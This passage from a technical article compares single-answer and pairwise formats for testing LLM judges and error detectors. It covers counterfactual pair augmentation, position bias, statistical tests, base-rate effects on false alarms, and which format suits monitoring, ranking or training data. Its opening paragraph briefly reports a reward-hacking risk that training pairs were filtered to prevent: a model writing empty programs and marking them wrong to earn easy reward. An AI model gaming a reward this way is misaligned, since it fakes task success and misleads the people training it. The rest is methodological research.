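Pairs can also serve as training material. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs and judge pairs of them at the same time. They used only pairs with at least one correct program, because the model could otherwise earn an easy reward by writing empty solutions and marking them as wrong. On LiveCodeBench v5, the trained model reached 53.9% when it selected programs by comparing them, while a version that learned to judge single programs and selected by separate scores reached 47.4%. Training on pairs also improved the programs the model wrote, by about 3 to 9 points over training on programming alone. But Singh and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs, and a deployed monitor usually sees a single answer.

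Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, address that case. They start from the problem that answers to different questions differ in many ways at once, so labels on single answers don't reveal which feature made an answer wrong. Their method, CPA, adds a near-copy with the opposite label:

1. Take a question, an answer, a criterion and a label that says whether the answer meets the criterion.
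2. Have DeepSeek-V3.2 write another answer to the same question that should get the opposite label, with style, length and topic unchanged.
3. Have a second model, DeepSeek-R1, compare the two answers in both orders. Keep the pair only if both verdicts agree with the original label, and otherwise try again a limited number of times.
4. Train the judge on the single answers and the pairs together, with each pair in both orders.
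5. Use the judge on single answers only.

For the Zilpo Road question, the single item might be "U.S. Highway 70" with the label "wrong". The new answer would be "U.S. Highway 60", and the judge would learn from the pair that the number decides the label.

Zangooei and colleagues derive two conditions for the pairs to help. Let θ* be the model's parameters after ideal training on single answers, and let L be its error on pairs. The conditions are

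∇L(θ*) ≈ 0 and uᵀHu ≫ 0

Under the first condition, the error on pairs is already near its minimum at θ*, so training on pairs doesn't move the judge away from what works on single answers. In the second, H is the curvature of L, and u is a change to the parameters that alters how the judge applies the criterion. Under this condition, even a small u sharply raises the error on pairs. The pairs then determine the boundary between right and wrong more precisely than single answers do. Pairs that come from unrelated questions are unlikely to meet the first condition, so CPA builds each pair from an existing item.

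A separate version of Qwen3-8B was trained for each of six criteria, including hallucination, and all six versions were tested on single answers. The table gives their macro F1 scores.

| Training | Average of six criteria | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 88.7 |
| Single answers only | 87.9 | 94.9 |
| Pairs only | 75.9 | 90.8 |
| Merged judges | 86.6 | 90.9 |
| CPA | 90.4 | 99.6 |

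CPA improved on single-answer training by 2.5 points on average and by 4.7 points on hallucination. Training on pairs alone hardly helped, so skill at comparing answers does not by itself carry over to judging single ones. The merged judges were made by averaging the parameters of one model trained on single answers and another trained on pairs. Merging moves every parameter the same fraction of the way towards the second model, even where the pairs contain no useful information. Earlier work on the judge Prometheus 2 found that merging worked better than joint training, but its pairs came from a separate collection.

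The results are consistent with the two conditions but don't test them directly. CPA also gives the judge thousands of new answers to train on, and the main results include no judge trained on those answers one at a time, with their labels. Some of the 2.5 points may therefore come from the extra data rather than the pair format. The reported variation comes from rerunning the same trained judges, so it doesn't show how much the scores would change if the judges were retrained.

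The hallucination score of 99.6 may be weak evidence of how well a judge detects errors that a chatbot makes by itself. The test items probably come from HaluEval, one of the six datasets in the study, where false answers to questions are usually much longer than true ones. CPA's near-copies should discourage a judge from relying on length, since both answers in a pair are meant to be equally long. But the test answers keep their original lengths, so a judge could still use length to identify the false ones.

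## How should single and pairwise scores be reported and read together?

To find out what a second answer contributes, a tester should run the same matched pairs through all three formats and publish the results pair by pair. Published papers often omit even simpler precautions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* audits papers that use a language model as judge to compare systems, and reports that only 15.9% controlled the order of the answers and 45.8% reported any uncertainty.

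### A protocol for testing one detector

1. Before any run, decide how to count ties and unusable replies, and set some pairs aside for choosing a threshold.
2. Ask for a single judgment on each answer, in a fresh conversation each time.
3. Have the detector score each answer separately. If the prompt lists the possible scores, vary their order, because Xu and colleagues found that it affects the result.
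4. Show both answers together, once in each order. Tell the detector that exactly one is wrong, as the comparison of separate scores also assumes.
5. Give each format equal computation. Two joint prompts contain four answers between them, so run each single-answer prompt twice and average the results. Use the same limit on reasoning length throughout.
6. Report the hit rate and false-alarm rate of the single judgments, the accuracy of separate scoring, and the accuracy of joint comparison in each order. Give the number of ties and unusable replies beside each figure.
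7. Test the differences between formats on the same pairs.

Recent judges still need to see each pair in both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen 3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its replies came first, which is more than the median improvement of 7.0 points claimed in 53 published win-rate comparisons. The advantage varied by system and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it.

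The share of consistent verdicts also depends on how close in quality the paired texts are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) tested six models on texts that people had rated, and found position bias mostly on pairs of similar quality. A judge will therefore look more biased on a benchmark with many close pairs than on one with few.

Repeated runs are useful only if the judge runs again each time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a caching service at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeated judgments, which would have made every judge look perfectly consistent. In another test, one judge returned so many empty replies to longer prompts that it was excluded from the panel, and 12 of the 50 test items were excluded too.

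How testers count missing verdicts can change a score substantially. One citation checker in *HALLMARK* reached no verdict on 14% of entries. It caught 82.0% of the false citations when undecided entries counted as valid, and 99.2% when the testers left them out. Both figures are legitimate, but readers need to know which one a paper reports.

For step 7, McNemar's test uses only the pairs on which two formats disagree. If the format makes no difference, each is equally likely to be right on any of these pairs, so the test checks whether the split is more lopsided than coin flips would produce. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses an exact version to detect small losses from compressing a model. It also shows why ordinary error bars mislead here. If two versions of a model each score about 50% and differ on 10% of items, treating their scores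 as independent makes the standard error of the difference about 2.2 times too large.

McNemar's test needs every pair to be scored as either right or wrong. When ties earn half a point, a tester can instead resample whole pairs many times, keeping pairs from the same source together, and see how much the difference varies. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined nine pairs of models ranked next to each other on a leaderboard and found that the benchmark was too small to reliably separate the models in four of those pairs. Allowing for the grouping of questions by subject raised that number to six.

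### Four patterns of high and low scores

Whether a pairwise score is high depends on the single score. If a detector judges 70% of single answers correctly, a pairwise score of 77% is ordinary, but 90% is unusually high and needs an explanation.

| Single | Pairs | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Badly placed threshold | Choose a new threshold on the reserved pairs and rescore |
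| Low | High | Some questions make every answer look wrong | Compare the pooled AUROC with separate scores on matched pairs |
| Low | High | A cue visible only in contrast | Reverse or remove the cue and repeat the joint comparison |
| High | Low | Position bias | Compare accuracy in the two orders |
| High | Low | Distraction by style | Rewrite the answers so that style favours the right one |
| High | High | Skill, or traces of how the errors were made | Test on spontaneous errors and run a text-only baseline |
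| Low | Low | Missing knowledge, or wrong labels | Supply a correct reference, then have people check the labels |

When a judge scores low on single answers but high on pairs, the easiest explanation to check is its threshold for flagging an error, which can account for large differences between judges. In *PersEvalBench*, GLM-5 recognized 64.3% of the errors and flagged 12.2% of the right replies, for a balanced accuracy of 76%. Qwen3-32B recognized 32.0% and flagged 2.5%, for a balanced accuracy of 65%. Both pairs of rates correspond to a d' (the ability to separate wrong replies from right ones, independent of threshold) of about 1.5, and with its best threshold Qwen3-32B would reach a balanced accuracy of about 77%. The estimate is rough because most errors counted as recognized only if the judge named the right type.

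Changing the prompt moved this threshold without improving the judge's underlying ability to tell errors from correct replies. When *PersEvalBench* asked the judges to identify the relevant user information first, Qwen3-32B recognized 42.4% of the errors and flagged 6.0% of the correct replies. Its balanced accuracy rose by about three points but its d' fell slightly, so a tester who saw only the balanced accuracy would have thought the new prompt was better.

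If separate scores on matched pairs are already high, the threshold and the differences between questions are enough to explain the gap. If joint comparison scores well above separate scoring, the leading explanation is a cue that the judge detects only when it compares the two answers directly. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found such a case among models that judge speech. One judge gave louder recordings the same average score as the originals but preferred the louder version in 59.1% of direct comparisons. A coarse scale could also have hidden this preference, so the tester should try probability-weighted scores before concluding that the cue affects only direct comparisons.

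**When the single score is high and the pairwise score is low**, comparing accuracy in the two answer orders helps identify the cause. Position bias makes a detector accurate in one order and inaccurate in the other. Distraction by style lowers accuracy in both, because order doesn't change which answer is more polished. If accuracy recovers after a rewrite that gives the right answer the same polish, style was the cause. If accuracy stays low in both orders after the rewrite, the detector may be confusing the labels or misreading the question. The tester can check this by asking it to pick the right answer instead of the wrong one.

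When **both scores are high**, the result may not carry over to other material. *RealMath-Eval* had the same judges grade solutions written by models and by high-school students. Gemini 3 Pro's grade was off by at least two points on 12.8% of the model-written solutions and 28.7% of the students'. A second human grader marked 50 of the students' solutions and never differed from the first by two points or more.

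When both scores are low, giving the detector a reference can show whether it lacked the facts. If the detector still fails, either it has trouble applying the facts or the labels are wrong. *PersEvalBench* ran a similar check on single judgments by marking the parts of the conversation that mattered. The four judges with published results recognized only 1.5 to 4 percentage points more errors, so finding the information was not their main problem.

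### A cross-table on invented data

Overall scores don't show which pairs a detector newly gets right or wrong when it compares the two answers. A tester can find these pairs by grouping all the pairs by their single judgments and then checking the results from the other formats within each group. The table below does this for 1,000 invented pairs. For simplicity, no scores tie and no joint verdict changes with the order of the answers.

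| Single judgments | Pairs | Right by separate scores | Right in joint comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got both answers right | 480 | 470 | 456 |
| Accepted both | 320 | 240 | 272 |
| Rejected both | 160 | 110 | 112 |
| Reversed them | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 830 | 860 |

The detector caught the wrong answer 64% of the time (the first and third groups) and passed the right answer 80% of the time (the first and second groups), so its balanced accuracy is 72%. Separate scoring adds 11 points, and seeing both answers adds another 3.

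Most of the gain comes from the 320 pairs in which the detector accepted both answers. Its separate scores ranked the wrong answer lower in 75% of these pairs, so it had some evidence of the error, but not enough to reach its threshold. Joint comparison raised this to 85%. In the first group, joint comparison got 24 pairs wrong that the detector had judged correctly one answer at a time. These 24 pairs are worth checking for position bias or distraction by style.

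The detector accepts both answers or rejects both in 480 pairs, compared with about 416 if the two verdicts in a pair were independent. Some questions evidently make both answers look right or both look wrong.

The rows can mislead because luck affects which group a pair falls into. The detector reversed 40 pairs partly through bad luck, so almost any second test would do better on them. The first group benefited from good luck, so a second test would tend to do worse on it. To control for this, the tester sorts the pairs by the first run of the repeated single judgments from step 5 and checks how the second run does in each group. Only a change larger than the one between these runs can count as an effect of the format.

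Suppose that joint comparison was right and separate scoring wrong on 90 pairs, and the reverse was true on 60. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the three-point difference, while a test that treated the formats as separate samples would give about 0.06. By Kotawala's formula, a tester would need about 1,300 pairs to detect a true difference of this size 80% of the time, so a benchmark with 200 pairs has too few to do so reliably.

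*PersEvalBench* makes a partial version of this table possible with real data. On 50 conversations, five judges assessed each reply alone, first with the full history and then without the parts about the user's relevant preferences. The published rates imply these averages:

| Single judgments | Full history | Relevant parts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the right reply, recognized the error | 64.0% | 19.6% |
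| Flagged the right reply, recognized the error | 0.4% | 41.2% |
| Flagged the right reply, missed or misnamed the error | 12.0% | 26.4% |
| Accepted the right reply, missed or misnamed the error | 23.6% | 12.8% |

The judges recognized almost as many errors without the relevant history (60.8%) as with it (64.4%). But without it, they had largely stopped telling the replies apart and were flagging both. Reporting only the detection rate would have hidden this change.

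### Why a pairwise score cannot predict performance in use

A detector can score well on pairs and still raise mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Under the normal-curve model, a detector that catches 80% of errors and passes 80% of correct answers finds the wrong answer in about 88% of matched pairs. If it monitors 1,000 answers, of which 50 contain an error, it catches 40 of the errors but also flags 190 of the 950 correct answers. Only 40 of its 230 alarms, or 17%, are right.

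The pairwise score cannot show this because every pair contains exactly one wrong answer, which fixes the error rate at one half whatever the rate in use. A stricter threshold would help, but for half of its alarms to be right, the same detector would have to miss about two-thirds of the errors, and its pairwise score would still be 88%.

An error rate of 5% is realistic. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim for several 2025 models. Retraining a model can change the rate sharply. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) found invented currency figures in 5.4% of a small model's financial summaries, and in 82.5% after they trained it further on financial writing. The last column below shows the result of applying the 80% detector at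 each rate.

| Source of the answers | Answers with an error | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Financial model after training | 82.5% | 95% |
| Balanced benchmark | 50% | 80% |
| OpenAI o3 | 22.0% | 53% |
| gpt-5-main | 11.6% | 34% |
| Financial model before training | 5.4% | 19% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.8% | 17% |

When the monitored model makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the detector's alarms are correct. The table assumes that the detector's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, which is optimistic because a better model's remaining errors may be harder to spot.

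Real detectors show the same drop. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports results for one detector on three datasets. In two of them, at least 82% of the cases were of the kind the detector was meant to detect, and its alarms were right 95.5% of the time on average. In the third, only 10.5% of the cases were of that kind, and its alarms were right 18.3% of the time, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' rule had predicted from the detector's hit and false-alarm rates.

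When errors are rare, the false-alarm rate matters more than the hit rate. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 both caught about 91% of the false citations in *HALLMARK*, but Opus also flagged 15.4% of the genuine ones and DeepSeek 70.2%. If 2% of citations were false, about one in nine of the citations Opus flagged would actually be false, compared with about one in 39 for DeepSeek.

The share of flagged answers is also a poor estimate of the error rate. The 80% detector flags 23% of the answers when only 5% are wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that, for error detection, takes this form:

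error rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Here it gives (23% − 20%) / (80% − 20%), or 5%. The tester has to estimate both rates from answers that people have checked, and the final margin of error should include the uncertainty in those estimates.

### What a single accuracy figure hides

Single judgments are closer to real use than pairwise choices, but one accuracy figure for them can also mislead. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces PARCEL, a legal benchmark built from decisions of New York's highest court. The detector reads a full decision and a short claim about it, then says whether the decision supports the claim, refutes it or doesn't address it. Of the 3,396 claims, half are refuted, a quarter are supported and a quarter are not found in the decision. The last two columns give the share of unsupported claims that each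 model accepted as supported.

| Model | Accuracy | Refuted claims accepted | Not-found claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 94% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Six of the seven models reach 90% accuracy, but they accept between 3.7% and 13.4% of not-found claims, which the decision doesn't address. A lawyer is least likely to notice these errors, since nothing in the decision contradicts the claims. Refuted claims are easier and make up half of the benchmark, so they raise the accuracy. Llama's 81% accuracy understates its weakness, since it accepts nearly half of the not-found claims.

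The more accurate model isn't necessarily the safer one, either. Kimi K2 Thinking is one point more accurate than GLM-4.7 but accepts more unsupported claims overall, 4.4% against 4.0%. GLM-4.7 is better at rejecting refuted claims and Kimi at rejecting not-found ones, so a law firm's choice depends on which kind it meets more often.

The benchmark has a larger share of unsupported claims than real briefs, in which lawyers mostly cite decisions that do support them. About 21% of the claims that gpt-oss-120b accepted in the benchmark were unsupported. If 5% of the claims in a brief were of the not-found kind and the rest were supported, less than 1% of the claims the model accepted would be unsupported. It would still accept about one in seven of the unsupported claims.

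Some of these acceptances are arguable. In one case, the decision cited a traffic law only by number, while the claim described the offence in plain English. The benchmark counts the claim as not found, although the description is legally accurate.

Comparing each supported claim side by side with its altered copy would have hidden the problem. A detector that rated both claims acceptable, but the supported one slightly higher, would have chosen correctly every time.

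### Matching the format to the purpose

**Monitoring** requires single judgments of the deployed system's own answers, made at the threshold the monitor will use. The useful figures are the share of errors caught and the number of false alarms per thousand answers. A pairwise score can show that a detector picks up useful evidence of errors, but the developer still has to find a threshold that turns that evidence into accurate single judgments.

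Joint comparison has its strongest case in ranking systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* measured how reliably a single judge orders systems, on a scale where 1 means that its scores reflect only real differences between them. With unlimited test items, a current judge that scored replies separately would reach 0.80 to 0.92 on three popular benchmarks. Joint comparison in both orders would reach 0.99, though this estimate rests on only 11 systems. A reliable ranking can still be wrong, because judges that share a bias toward long answers will agree on the wrong order.

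Ranking systems by error rates estimated from single judgments can also mislead, because the judge may be more accurate on one system's answers than on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Gemma 4 31B judged biology answers from two models, with a balanced accuracy of 59% on Gemma 3's answers and 76% on Qwen 2.5's. Correcting both models' scores with the same hit and false-alarm rates can then make the less accurate model look better. The tester needs checked answers from each model to estimate these rates separately.

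**Training data** can require either format. For preference pairs, a developer might keep only those on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This removes unreliable labels, but also many of the close pairs, which may be the most useful for training. For labels on single answers, the detector's usefulness depends on the error rate. In the example above, the 80% detector flags 230 answers, but 190 of them are correct, so they would make a poor collection of errors. Only 10 of the 770 answers it passes are wrong, so the same detector is useful for filtering errors out of a set of answers.

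**Diagnosis** requires all three formats, plus reference-guided judgment when the detector may lack the relevant knowledge. Individual pairs matter more here than averages. A developer who wants to know why comparison fails should start with pairs like the 24 in the invented table, where the detector judged each answer correctly on its own but chose the wrong one when comparing them.
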